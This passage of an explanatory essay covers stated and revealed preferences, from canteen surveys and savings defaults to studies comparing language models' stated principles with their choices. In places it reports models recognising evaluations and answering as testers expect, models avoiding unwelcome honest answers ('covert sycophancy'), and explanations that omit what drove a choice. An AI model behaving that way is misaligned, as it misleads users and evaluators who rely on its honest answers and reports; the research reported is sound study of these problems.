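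Suppose Ana's canteen sells fresh fruit for $1 more than tinned fruit, and 73% of customers choose fresh. The log-odds are 1, so freshness is worth 1 more to them than the extra dollar. With c at 0, the weights on freshness and a dollar could be 2 and −1, or 5 and −4. Both pairs fit the sales equally well, but if the price difference rose to $3, 27% of customers would still choose fresh under the first pair, and almost nobody would under the second.

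A survey can include prices that the canteen has never charged, so it can show how people trade freshness against money. Suppose 73% of people say they would choose fresh fruit if both cost the same, and 62% say they would if fresh cost $1 more. The log-odds are 1 and 0.5, so in the survey freshness has a weight of 1 and a dollar has a weight of −0.5. The sales show how reliably people act on this trade-off. At a difference of $1, the survey's log-odds are half as large as those in the sales, so the survey's β is 0.5 and the shared weights are 2 and −1.

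To check whether the weights agree, the researcher needs purchases at several prices, so that each source gives its own estimate. The table shows two possible survey results.

| Source | Freshness | Each extra dollar | What freshness is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canteen sales | 2 | −1 | $2 |
| Survey with the same weights and more noise | 1 | −0.5 | $2 |
| Survey in which money matters less | 1 | −0.25 | $4 |

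In the second row, both numbers are half those in the sales, so a lower β explains the difference. No single β explains the third row, which shows the pattern hypothetical bias would produce if people cared less about imaginary dollars than real ones.

Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere turned this comparison into a statistical test in 1993. The researcher fits each source separately, then fits both together with shared weights and a free β, and calculates

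2 × (L_sales + L_survey − L_pooled),

where each L is the logarithm of the highest probability that the model can give to the data. If the weights agree, this number approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of estimates that sharing saves. Here the separate fits need two weights each, and the pooled fit needs two weights and one β, so sharing saves one. If the three values of L are −500, −400 and −906, the statistic is 12, well above the usual threshold of 3.84 for one degree of freedom, and the researcher rejects shared weights. Leaving β free is essential. Otherwise the noisier survey in the second row could fail the test even though people wanted the same things.

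A failed test shows that this model can't explain both sources with one set of weights, but not which source is biased. People may have ignored the price in the survey, or a display may have tempted them in the canteen. The sources may also differ for reasons unrelated to bias. Different people may have answered the survey, customers may have been unable to tell which fruit was fresh, or the model may leave out a queue for the fresh fruit. With enough data, the test will fail even if the difference is trivial.

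Passing the test doesn't prove agreement either, since small samples may hide a real difference, and an advertisement could distort purchases and answers in the same way. In the first canteen example, the test couldn't have failed, because the pooled model had three parameters to fit three numbers, one from the sales and two from the survey. The pooled estimate of freshness's value in dollars came entirely from the survey, which is where hypothetical bias would enter. Pooling is therefore hardest to check when purchases provide the least information about the trade-off and the survey is most needed.

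If the test fails, a researcher can let the weight on price differ between the sources and keep the other weights the same. She should use the weight from the sales data to predict sales, but to decide what would be good for the customers, she first needs to explain why the weights differ.

### Which source to trust

The table gives four explanations of why Ana might say "fruit" and take cake.

| Explanation | What happens in Ana's case | What her friend should go by |
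|---|---|---|
| Careless or flattering answers | She answers without thinking, or wants to sound healthy | The cake |
| Temptation | She wants fruit but gives in at the counter | Her answer |
| Different questions | She says what would be better for her and takes what she will enjoy | Each, for the question it answers |
| No settled preference | She goes by whatever comes to mind at the time | Neither |

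In the payment experiments, people named higher prices when they didn't have to pay. This favours the explanation that people give careless or flattering answers, at least about money. But actions can also be meant to impress, as Beshears and colleagues argue against economists who dismiss self-reports. Ana, for example, might order fruit because a colleague is watching.

Beshears and colleagues call the preferences that represent a person's actual interests *normative preferences*. They list five circumstances in which choices are a poor guide to these preferences: when people passively accept a default, face a complicated decision, have little experience with the decision, are targeted by marketing, or face costs and benefits that come at different times.

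They illustrate the last with an investment that costs 4 and pays back 6 one period later. Suppose a person counts everything in the future at half its value. Well in advance, both amounts lie in the future, so the investment is worth −2 + 3 = 1 to her. When the day comes, she counts the cost in full, so the investment is worth −4 + 3 = −1. She will commit to investing if she can do so early, and otherwise she will never invest. Her actions reveal two conflicting preferences, and trusting the earlier choice is a normative assumption, as it is with the dessert Ana orders in the morning.

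Beshears and colleagues find similar conflicts in how people save. At one company, two-thirds of the employees who answered a survey said they were saving too little. A third of them said they would increase their contributions within two months, and almost none did. They may have procrastinated or not meant what they said. Better evidence comes from four companies that changed the default for new employees. When employees had to sign up for the savings plan, 25% to 43% had joined six months after being hired. When the company enrolled them unless they objected, 86% to 96% were in the plan.

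The change of default is unlikely to have altered so many people's long-term goals, so under at least one of the two systems, many employees' behaviour didn't reflect what they wanted. When companies instead required employees to choose whether to join by a deadline, the participation rate was between those of the two systems, but closer to that of the automatic one. That fits the employees' statements that they should save more, although being told to decide may itself suggest that saving is sensible.

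Smokers' actions support what they say about wanting to quit. In an American survey, 70% of smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had tried in the past year, stopping for at least a day before starting again. Stopping is difficult, so these attempts are harder to dismiss than survey answers. An observer who looked only at cigarette purchases over the whole year would miss them.

Sometimes later choices are a better guide than earlier ones. New credit card holders pay five times as much in fees as people with at least four years' experience, after allowing for other differences. After paying a fee, a person is a third less likely to pay it again the next month. Most newcomers evidently weren't paying late because they thought it was worth the fee. But experience helps only if people get feedback, and people can't learn how much to save for retirement by retiring several times. Experience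 doesn't necessarily stop people from giving in to temptation either, as Ana's ten years of lunches suggest.

Beshears and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of evidence, including the choices of trained people and of people who say they are confident in their decisions. They would give self-reports some weight without taking them at face value. Their most explicit method is to model behaviour and the errors in it, then state separately which of the estimated motives count as the person's interests, so that readers can see the normative assumption.

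### When the answers concern different things

What people say and what they choose can also differ when they answer carefully and nothing tempts them. *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 2,699 people about imaginary decisions, including one between a job that paid $80,000 and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep and a job that paid $140,000 and allowed six. It asked many of them both which job they would choose and which would make them happier.

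| Answers about happiness and choice | Patients in a Denver waiting room | National telephone sample | Cornell students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happier with more sleep, would choose it | 58% | 74% | 29% |
| Happier with more money, would choose it | 29% | 18% | 46% |
| Happier with more sleep, would choose money | 12% | 7% | 23% |
| Happier with more money, would choose sleep | 1% | 1% | 1% |

(The students' figures leave out the 8% who expected to be equally happy either way.)

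Across all the decisions, the two answers agreed 83% of the time. Careless mistakes should have gone in both directions about equally often, but in the job example nearly everyone who switched did so towards money. The same tendency appeared in all seven decisions between more money and something else, such as time with friends or a shorter commute. When the researchers asked students to choose between an apple and an orange as a check, only 5% gave conflicting answers, with no clear direction.

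People's own happiness predicted their choices better than anything else the researchers measured, but a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status also helped explain them. Someone who says that one job would make her happier but that she would choose a better-paid one to support her family isn't necessarily making a mistake, because she is answering two different questions.

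Both answers in this study were hypothetical, so it tests whether the question alone can create a gap, without comparing words with actions. Money counted for less in predictions of happiness than in hypothetical choices, and the payment experiments suggest that it counts for less in hypothetical choices than in real ones. An observer who estimated the value of sleep from answers about happiness would therefore probably overestimate how much pay people would actually give up for it.

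Benjamin and colleagues note that self-reports may be more informative than real choices when temptation, social pressure or bargaining within a family distorts what people do, but they don't claim to know which of the two better reflects what people want.

### What people click on

Social media companies learn from their users' actions on a huge scale. An *engagement-based* algorithm ranks posts by how likely the user is to interact with them, such as by replying, sharing or clicking. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm selected with those that users would have seen in newest-first order. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

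The algorithm amplified emotional posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users also did not prefer the political posts it selected. Ranking by engagement matched users' stated preferences poorly, at least for political posts.

Temptation may explain this gap, since outrageous posts are hard to ignore. The algorithm may also misinterpret what users do. If Ana replies to a post to correct it, her reply doesn't mean that she wants more posts like it. In the terms of Jeon and colleagues' model, the algorithm has the wrong grounding. Users might also give answers that flatter themselves, because few people like to admit that they enjoy a fight. The audit shows that the gap exists but doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

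Milli and colleagues also examined what would happen if the platform ranked posts by users' stated preferences. Users would see less angry, partisan and hostile content, but possibly more posts that agreed with their existing views. Someone who values hearing the other side in principle may still rate its posts poorly one at a time. The researchers therefore suggest balancing engagement against stated preferences. A platform could do this by ranking each post by

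a × predicted engagement + (1 − a) × predicted rating.

It would still have to choose a value for a. Picking the value that keeps people on the site longest would favour engagement again, and picking the one that gets the highest ratings would favour what people say.

### Answers without a settled preference

All of this assumes that people have a preference to report. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse described surveys that had asked the same people the same questions months apart. On many policy issues, many people's later answers were almost unrelated to their earlier ones. He concluded that these people had no real opinion but had answered anyway, and called such answers *non-attitudes*.

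*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the people who rate text for AI companies often do the same. It distinguishes non-attitudes from *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A constructed preference may be sincere, but a different wording could have produced a different one.

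Their most direct evidence comes from PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which one person's ratings of the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as confusion about the task and one as a real but unsettled view. They selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The classification also relied on their judgement of whether the content gave anyone a reason to have a preference.

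In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. The annotators had all passed attention checks, which makes carelessness less likely but doesn't rule out occasional lapses.

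To see whether this affects the labels that AI companies use, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator. They grouped the prompts by theme and divided the variance of her ratings within a theme by the variance expected from the same number of her ratings drawn at random. A ratio near 1 means her ratings vary as much within a theme as they do in general. Annotators with below-median ratios rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the others. They then simulated panels of five annotators who decided by majority whether a prompt scored above 50, and report that removing the inconsistent annotators flipped the label of 18.6% of prompts.

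The more detailed results suggest a smaller effect. Labels flipped for 17 prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half of the annotators, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. If these counts are out of all 150 prompts, 17 is about 11%, and only the two counts added together come to nearly 19%. Li and colleagues also chose borderline prompts, intending 64% of them to fall near the middle of the scale, so labels would probably flip less often in an ordinary dataset.

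A more serious problem is that the ratio may not measure inconsistency. Suppose five prompts about weapons range from a history question to a request for instructions. One annotator rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Another objects to the whole subject and rates them all 90. If both use the full scale elsewhere, the first has a ratio near 1 and the second a ratio of 0, so the method treats the first as unreliable, even though she may have judged each prompt carefully. The second annotator is also stricter, since she rates even the history question 90. Some of the 13-point difference could therefore reflect a real disagreement about mild prompts, and removing the annotators with high ratios would remove one side of that disagreement.

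Li and colleagues interpret disagreement in the same dataset mainly as a difference in values. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ratings, and more educated people lower ones. Predictions tailored to individuals were also more accurate, which would be hard to achieve if each person answered at random. But a model that used only annotators' traits explained just 2.3% of the variation in ratings, so unmeasured values and noise could both account for much of the rest.

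Asking people the same question again would help separate the two. Someone with a settled view should usually repeat her answer, while someone without one may not. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a project costing $5,000. But repetition can't detect every problem. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give the same answer each time, even if the company meant something else. A person can also repeat a mistake, as Ana may have done for ten years.

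## Stated and revealed preferences in language models

A person who is asked the same question twice may remember her first answer and repeat it to seem consistent. A language model has no such memory if each question starts a new conversation, so researchers can ask it the same thing hundreds of times, change one word or swap the order of the options, and see how its answers change. This makes language models convenient for studying the gap between what an agent says it prefers and what it chooses, although it is less clear what counts as a stated preference or a choice in a language model.

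Researchers find a model's stated preferences by asking it about general principles, such as whether privacy matters more than truthfulness. They look for its revealed preferences in two ways. Some describe a detailed situation and ask the model what it would do. Others offer it two tasks and have it carry out the one it picks. Economists require a revealed preference to come from a choice that has consequences for the chooser, and only the second method meets that requirement. The first method yields hypothetical choices, such as whether to swerve a car, so comparing them with stated principles means comparing two kinds of statement.

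### Principles and scenarios

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, made this kind of comparison. They wrote 23 general questions about morality, risk, fairness and similar matters, and asked each in ten paraphrased versions to estimate how often a model endorsed a principle. They then gave the model several related scenarios and counted how often its choices followed that principle. The deviation is the difference between the two rates:

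D = |P(principle in scenarios) − P(principle in general questions)|.

The researchers tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They left Claude out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions, even though the questions asked it to pick a side. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT and 0.355 for Gemini. For example, a model with a deviation of that size could endorse a principle 90% of the time and follow it a little over half the time.

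In one case, GPT answered that people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner. Playing a man called Peter, it chose the more attractive of two women. Playing Kate, a woman with the same looks and income as Peter, it chose the man who earned more. When the researchers asked why, GPT cited compatibility and did not mention gender, the only thing about the chooser that had changed.

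This is good evidence that a model's explanation can omit what drove its choice, but weaker evidence of a gap between its stated and revealed preferences. The general question was about what people do, and the scenario was about what Kate would do, so a model could answer both without drawing on any preference of its own. Lydia Nottingham, a co-author of a later study of the gap, objects in a blog post to giving models human identities in this way. In another case, GPT approved of sacrificing one life to save five, and would swerve a car into one person to save five, but not into two. A person could consistently accept killing one to save five and reject killing two. GPT's reasons are more clearly inconsistent, because it justified refusing to hit two people by saying that it shouldn't target new victims, which would also rule out hitting one.

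Chance also adds to the deviation, because D can't be negative. With ten answers on each side, a model that answered at random with even odds would have an average deviation of about 0.18.

Gu and colleagues also measured the gap by *KL divergence*, which compares two sets of probabilities. GPT scored 0.697 and Gemini 0.424, and the researchers conclude that context changes GPT's internal reasoning more deeply. The scores don't support that conclusion, because both measures use the same observed answers. KL divergence gives more weight to a shift if the model started out nearly certain. A fall from 95% to 65% scores 0.43, while a rise from 50% to 80% scores 0.19. GPT's higher score may therefore reflect more one-sided answers to the general questions.

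### What neutral answers do to the gap

Claude's neutral answers were a problem for Gu and colleagues, but other researchers have studied such answers directly. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied how 24 language models ranked 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. For the stated ranking, the models compared the values in pairs. For the revealed ranking, they responded to 3,000 dilemmas, many of which gave the model the role of an AI system at work, such as one monitoring a clinical trial. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for the values behind the other action.

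The researchers compared the two rankings by Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [n × (n² − 1)],

where d is the difference between a value's two ranks and n is the number of values. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones give about 0, and opposite ones give −1. With 16 values, a correlation of 0.2 means that a value's two ranks typically differ by about six places, and a correlation of 0.7 means that they differ by three or four.

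In some versions of the test, the models had to choose one of the two options. In others, they could also answer that the two were equal or that it depends.

| Where models could answer neutrally | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | Varied widely between models |
| In the abstract questions only | Much higher for many models; for Llama 3.1 405B it rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 |
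| In the abstract questions and the dilemmas | Near zero or negative for many models |

The second row is easy to explain. Suppose a model reliably puts truthfulness above creativity but has no view on privacy and respect. If it has to choose between privacy and respect, something incidental will decide, such as which one comes first, and this answer will count as much as the firm one. A neutral option lets the researchers leave it out. Models used the option in at least 48% of the abstract comparisons, so many of their forced answers probably expressed no firm priority. The higher correlation therefore doesn't mean that the models became more consistent. The researchers had stopped counting answers that said little about their priorities. (They also seem to have changed the wording of the questions, which may explain part of the rise.)

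Neutral answers have the opposite effect in the dilemmas because they leave too few choices to base a ranking on. Some Mistral models answered neutrally in almost every dilemma. A ranking based on their few remaining choices is mostly noise, which pushes its correlation with any other ranking toward zero. A correlation near zero is therefore not evidence that a model violates its principles. Answering "it depends" may even be the most sensible response to a hard dilemma.

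The answers a researcher allows can also affect whether the gap between stated and revealed preferences appears to shrink as models improve. When only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers, more capable models had higher correlations between the two (ρ = 0.58 across 16 models). In the other two formats, capability made no clear difference.

Mahajan and colleagues then tried to raise the correlation between stated and revealed preferences by giving each model its own stated ranking and telling it to follow the higher-ranked value in every dilemma. This often lowered the correlation, and did so consistently for the Claude models. One possible reason is that each model had to work out which values an action supported, and may have disagreed with the official labels, which another language model had assigned and people had checked. A model could then follow its ranking and still appear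 to break it.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made models act on their choices. They tested 20 models from ten companies, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each trial, a model named one of two options on the first line of its response and then worked on it.

| Choice | Trials per model | Main result |
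|---|---|---|
| A task or a version twice as long | 900 | Models usually chose the short version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors |
| Two questions to answer | 900 | Nearly every model liked "leisure" questions best; all disliked recommending products and making ethical judgements |
| Two pieces of professional work | 720 | Models favoured scientific and technical work over real estate |

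The researchers scored the options in Elo points, the units of chess ratings. Elo scores use the Boltzmann formula on a different scale, in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. The best-liked and least-liked types of question were typically more than 600 points apart, so a model would choose the best-liked type about 97% of the time. Questions whose honest answer the asker would not welcome scored 310 points lower than otherwise similar questions, so a model would choose the similar question about 86% of the time. The researchers call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids giving the unwelcome answer instead of flattering the user.

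They also found large biases towards either the first or the second option. The most extreme was in Llama 3.3 70B, which chose the first of two equally attractive pieces of work at odds of 257 to 1. Someone who asked the model only once would have mistaken this bias for a strong preference. The bias is like the constant that economists add when they pool survey data with purchase data. Because the researchers randomised the order of the options, they could estimate the bias and remove it from the scores.

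Making the model do the task it chooses improves on scenarios, because the choice determines what happens next. For professional work, the researchers cut off the output after 300 tokens (short pieces of text), but the model didn't know this when it chose. Wang and colleagues also compare their design to experiments in which people have a reason to choose truthfully. But unlike a shopper buying fruit, who gives up money she could have spent on something else, a model that picks 160 temperature conversions over 80 gives up nothing unless it already minds tedious work, and the experiment was supposed to find out whether it does.

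The result about leisure also needs caution. A language model wrote these questions to elicit the kind of essay that models produce when they can write about anything, while all the other questions in that comparison came from people on Quora. The models may have liked the subjects, or they may have responded to the style of machine-written text, although the researchers tried to make the questions look human. The researchers also didn't ask models what they preferred in the abstract, so the study shows what models choose but not how far their choices differ from their stated preferences.

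### Fitting beliefs and errors too

A choice is hard to interpret without knowing what the model believes, as it was with Ana and the fruit. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, therefore asked models for their beliefs as well. A model read about a patient and then diagnosed the illness, ruled it out or deferred the decision. Separately, it stated the probability of illness and how bad it considered each kind of mistake. If the probability is p, the expected costs are

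- diagnosing the illness: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm;
- ruling it out: p × cost of a missed illness;
- deferring: a fixed cost.

Suppose a model states that a missed illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm. It should prefer diagnosing the illness to ruling it out whenever the probability of illness is above 10%. If it rules out the illness at 30%, it isn't following its stated costs. The researchers used the Boltzmann formula to find the costs that best explained each model's decisions, and checked how often each set of costs predicted what the model did.

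| Model | Decisions matching its stated costs | Decisions matching the fitted costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% |

The fitted costs had an advantage, because Yamin and colleagues had chosen them to match the model's decisions. In some settings the models also deferred almost every time, which a low cost of deferring easily explains. Even so, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning followed its stated costs less often than random choice among the three options would have. The fitted costs also changed with the prompt. When it included a probability of illness, models became more decisive, as if deferring had become more costly, although the researchers had meant this prompt to change only what the models believed.

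*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) applies joint modelling to games in which a player's own gain can conflict with other players' gains, equality and the environment. The model estimates both how much a player values each of these and several flaws in its play, such as planning only one step ahead or repeating the last move. Preferences estimated from 15 standard tests did not consistently predict how language models played, but a joint model fitted to one game still had some predictive value in the others.

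This suggests that choices in rich situations contain information that simple tests miss. But the researchers had told the language models to play 24 characters, each with its own priorities. The estimates therefore describe a language model following instructions about what to value, and may not apply to the same model without those instructions.

### Whether stable choices are preferences

Economists contrast statements, which cost nothing, with purchases, which cost money. That contrast largely disappears with language models, since the same trained system produces both the statement and the choice. The 16 values in *Mind the Gap* come from documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI set out how their models should behave. Training on such principles could shape a model's answers to abstract questions, its choices in dilemmas, or both, so a close match between the answers and the choices may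 show only that the training was consistent.

A model may also recognise a test and give the answers it expects the testers to want. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that recent models often recognise evaluations, but argue that this matters less in their study because most of the choices had no obviously right answer. Their argument is convincing for a choice between four metaphors and eight, but less so for obscene questions, and it doesn't apply to dilemmas about whether an AI system should lie.

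A good fit to the Boltzmann formula also does not show that a language model's choices reflect preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers can inspect how a language model makes a choice in a way they can't with a person. The model gives every possible next token a score and, in ordinary use, picks one with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. If the answer is a single token, such as "A" or "B", the formula therefore holds by construction, even if the scores reflect only the order of the options.

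Stable choices can most plausibly be called preferences if the word means only a lasting disposition to choose some things over others, which is how Wang and colleagues use it. They take no position on whether models feel anything. In their data, more capable models had stronger preferences and were less likely to choose in circles (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A). For professional work, the trend towards fewer circles largely disappeared when models with strong position biases were excluded. Models from different companies also ranked the types of question similarly, with a median correlation of 0.79. The researchers add that developers would not want to train some of these preferences, such as the dislike of tedious work. But they couldn't test the models before fine-tuning, so they don't know where the preferences came from.

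The main evidence against treating a model's stated preferences as something it wants comes from Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first had seven models choose between outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries. A single ranking for each model and subject predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. If the rankings reflected something the models wanted, the models should have done better work when the promised outcome was one they ranked highly.

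Promising the models an outcome they ranked highly did not improve their work. Judges who couldn't see the promises preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, with a confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. Even a promise to save 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no outcome at stake. The models could do better, because work done after an explicit appeal to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. They also did not ignore the promises entirely, since promising to fund something harmful made the work worse.

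A model may not have believed that a sponsor would pay, and its training may lead it to put the same effort into any task unless the prompt asks for more. Either would explain the result even if the model did prefer some outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman also did not test the most advanced models. Still, their result fits with other evidence. They report that Slama and colleagues had earlier found that models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed. In the games, too, estimates from one set of choices helped predict another. So far, models' preferences seem to carry over between choices but not to effort. In people, preferences and effort usually go together, as with the smokers who said they wanted to quit and had often tried to.

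## Whether new evidence removes the rationality assumption or moves it

Ana's friend started phoning her because he couldn't tell from her lunches whether she wanted cake, gave in to temptation or thought the fruit was spoiled. Her answers seemed to settle the matter, but only because he assumed that she says what she wants. A sceptic can object that he still relies on an assumption about her rationality, though it is now about how she answers questions rather than how she picks desserts.

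### Speech is part of the policy

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that any reward function fits any policy makes this objection precise. Ana's policy includes saying "fruit" into a phone, rating a meal and pushing a robot's arm, so the theorem applies to her actions and words together, with the same short proof. Even an observer who knew how she would answer every possible question could fit any reward function to her.

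The results about simplicity also apply to statements. If Ana sincerely loves fruit, the flipped account, in which she hates fruit and therefore praises it on the phone, fits every word she says and is about as short as the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their theorem to David Hume's argument that no "ought" follows from an "is". In that comparison, Ana's statements about her wants belong with the "is" facts, because speaking is part of her behavior.

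The new evidence is also consistent with the account on which Ana wants whatever she happens to do. Rawat and Rust give a version of this account for the Boltzmann formula, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. On this account, Ana likes taking cake at the counter and likes saying "fruit" on the phone, which doesn't help her friend choose a dessert.

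### Each channel adds an unknown

The objection also has a simple counting version. Let r be how much more Ana wants fresh fruit than cake, and suppose that unlimited data from channel i reveals

yᵢ = r + bᵢ.

Here bᵢ is the *channel bias*, a systematic difference between what the channel indicates and what she wants. It can come from temptation, a false belief or a wish to please. For simplicity, suppose her friend knows that β is 1 in every channel. Her lunches give y = −2, her phone answers give +2, and her shopping lists give +1. The table shows three of the many ways to explain these numbers.

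| | If she wants fruit by 2 | If she is indifferent | If she wants cake by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias at the counter | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| Bias on the phone | 0 | +2 | +4 |
| Bias in shopping lists | −1 | +1 | +3 |

Three channels give three equations in four unknowns, and k channels give k equations in k + 1 unknowns. Subtracting one equation from another removes r and leaves the difference between two biases. The friend therefore knows that the biases of the counter and the phone differ by 4, but not which of the two is misleading. Even if all three channels gave +2, the friend would learn only that the three biases were equal, and they could all be 0 or all be 4.

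### Five accounts of Ana

The friend reached a confident answer earlier because he considered only three accounts of Ana. After she said "fruit" and mentioned that she had thought the canteen's fruit was spoiled, he put the probability that she wanted fresh fruit at 0.987. In two other possible accounts, H4 and H5, she wants cake. In H4, she says "fruit" because she wants his approval. In H5, she also lies about having thought the fruit was spoiled, to explain why she never eats any. Both predict the same lunches as the other three, and all five start with equal probabilities.

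| Account | Chance of "fruit" | Chance of the remark about spoilage | Probability after the call | Chance that she takes fruit shown to be fresh | Probability if she takes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: wants cake | 12% | 10% | 0.007 | 12% | 0.002 |
| H2: wants fruit, gives in to temptation | 88% | 10% | 0.050 | 12% | 0.013 |
| H3: wants fruit, thinks it is spoiled | 88% | 90% | 0.447 | 88% | 0.857 |
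| H4: wants cake, seeks approval | 88% | 10% | 0.050 | 12% | 0.013 |
| H5: wants cake, also invents an excuse | 88% | 90% | 0.447 | 12% | 0.116 |

After the call, the probability that she wants fruit is only 0.497. H4 predicts the same answers as H2, and H5 the same as H3, so the call can't change the odds within either pair.

The friend can get better evidence by going to the canteen, cutting open a piece of fruit and showing Ana that it is fresh. If Ana then takes the fruit, the probability that she wants it rises to 0.87, because H5 predicts that she will find another reason to take cake. But someone could propose H6, that she wants cake and takes the fruit to avoid being caught in a lie. If H6 starts out as probable as each of the other hypotheses, the probability that she wants the fruit falls back to 0.47.

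A sceptic can keep adding accounts like this, but the friend doesn't have to treat them as equally likely. If he considers H4 and H5 each a tenth as likely as the first three accounts, the probability that she wants fruit is 0.90 after the phone call alone. This is reasonable, since few people would spend years hiding a liking for cake. But the conclusion depends heavily on his assumption about how honest people are with their friends, which he didn't learn from Ana.

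### Which options she had

The rationality assumption also returns in less obvious places, such as the choice set. An observer can get this set wrong, as with the road that Ana had never heard of. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) measured how much harm such mistakes can do.

The experiment used four grids containing lava and a goal. A simulated person chose the best path she could think of, and a robot interpreted her choice using the wrong list of alternatives. The table shows how much reward the robot lost on average compared with a robot that had the right list. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 2, and a negative loss means the wrong list helped.

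| Had she considered the best path? | How the robot's list differed from hers | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Left out some of her options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Added options she hadn't considered | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| No | Added options she hadn't considered | 0.23 |
| No | Both | 2.06 |

The median loss was 0 in every row, so a wrong list often did no harm. The average in the last row reflects a few large losses among 24 trials, the worst of which was 24.7. In one example, the person had thought of two bad paths and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list left out the other bad path, and every alternative it did include was shorter and had less lava. Her choice was therefore the worst on the list, and the robot concluded that she wanted to spend a long time in lava. The robot's ordinary mistake about which paths she had considered had the same effect as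 the theorem's reversed rewards.

Freedman and colleagues suggest using long lists, because adding the person's own options to the robot's list turns the last kind of error into the milder one above it. The milder kind can still do harm. In another test, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed she had rejected a path that avoided the lava, which led to a loss of 0.67. Longer lists also make errors harder to notice, because the person is less likely to pick an option that isn't on the list, which would reveal that the list is wrong.

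These simulations mostly used random lists, so they don't show how often real people cause such disasters. But they suggest another reason to ask Ana for comparisons, since her friend then supplies the options himself.

### Whether she is trying to teach

An observer also has to assume something about why a person is providing evidence. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, distinguish someone who just pursues her goal from someone who chooses her actions to teach a robot what the goal is. Suppose a robot has learned that walking on the pavement is fine, but not whether walking on the grass is. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a teacher crosses the grass to show that it is allowed.

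Now the robot sees someone use the pavement. If it started with even odds that grass is forbidden and expects a literal person, it raises the probability to 67%. If it expects a teacher, it becomes certain, because a teacher would have used the grass if that were allowed. A robot that wrongly expects a teacher therefore becomes far too confident, while one that wrongly expects a literal person learns too little.

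Milli and Dragan prove that the first mistake is never better than the second. They rank the four pairings from best to worst by how well the person and robot do together:

1. a teacher, with a robot that expects one;
2. a teacher, with a robot that expects a literal person;
3. a literal person, with a robot that expects one;
4. a literal person, with a robot that expects a teacher.

The first pairing is at least as good as the second, and the third at least as good as the fourth, because each robot responds in the best way to the person it expects. The second is at least as good as the third because the proof assumes that teaching helps a literal-minded robot.

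They then used data from 60 online workers who walked through grids in which tiles of three colours could be safe or costly. Some workers earned points only for their own walk. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also earn the learner's points. As the proof predicts, the robot that expected teaching did significantly worse with literal people than the robot that expected literal behaviour did with teachers. Even when people were trying to teach, the robot that expected literal behaviour did slightly better than the other robot, though not significantly.

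This was surprising, because the model of teaching had been fitted to data from such people and predicted their behavior fairly well. Part of the reason is that it fitted only 70% of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. In simulations, this mixture reduced the robot's accuracy to 90%, still higher than the literal-minded robot's. People must therefore have departed from the model in other ways the researchers couldn't identify.

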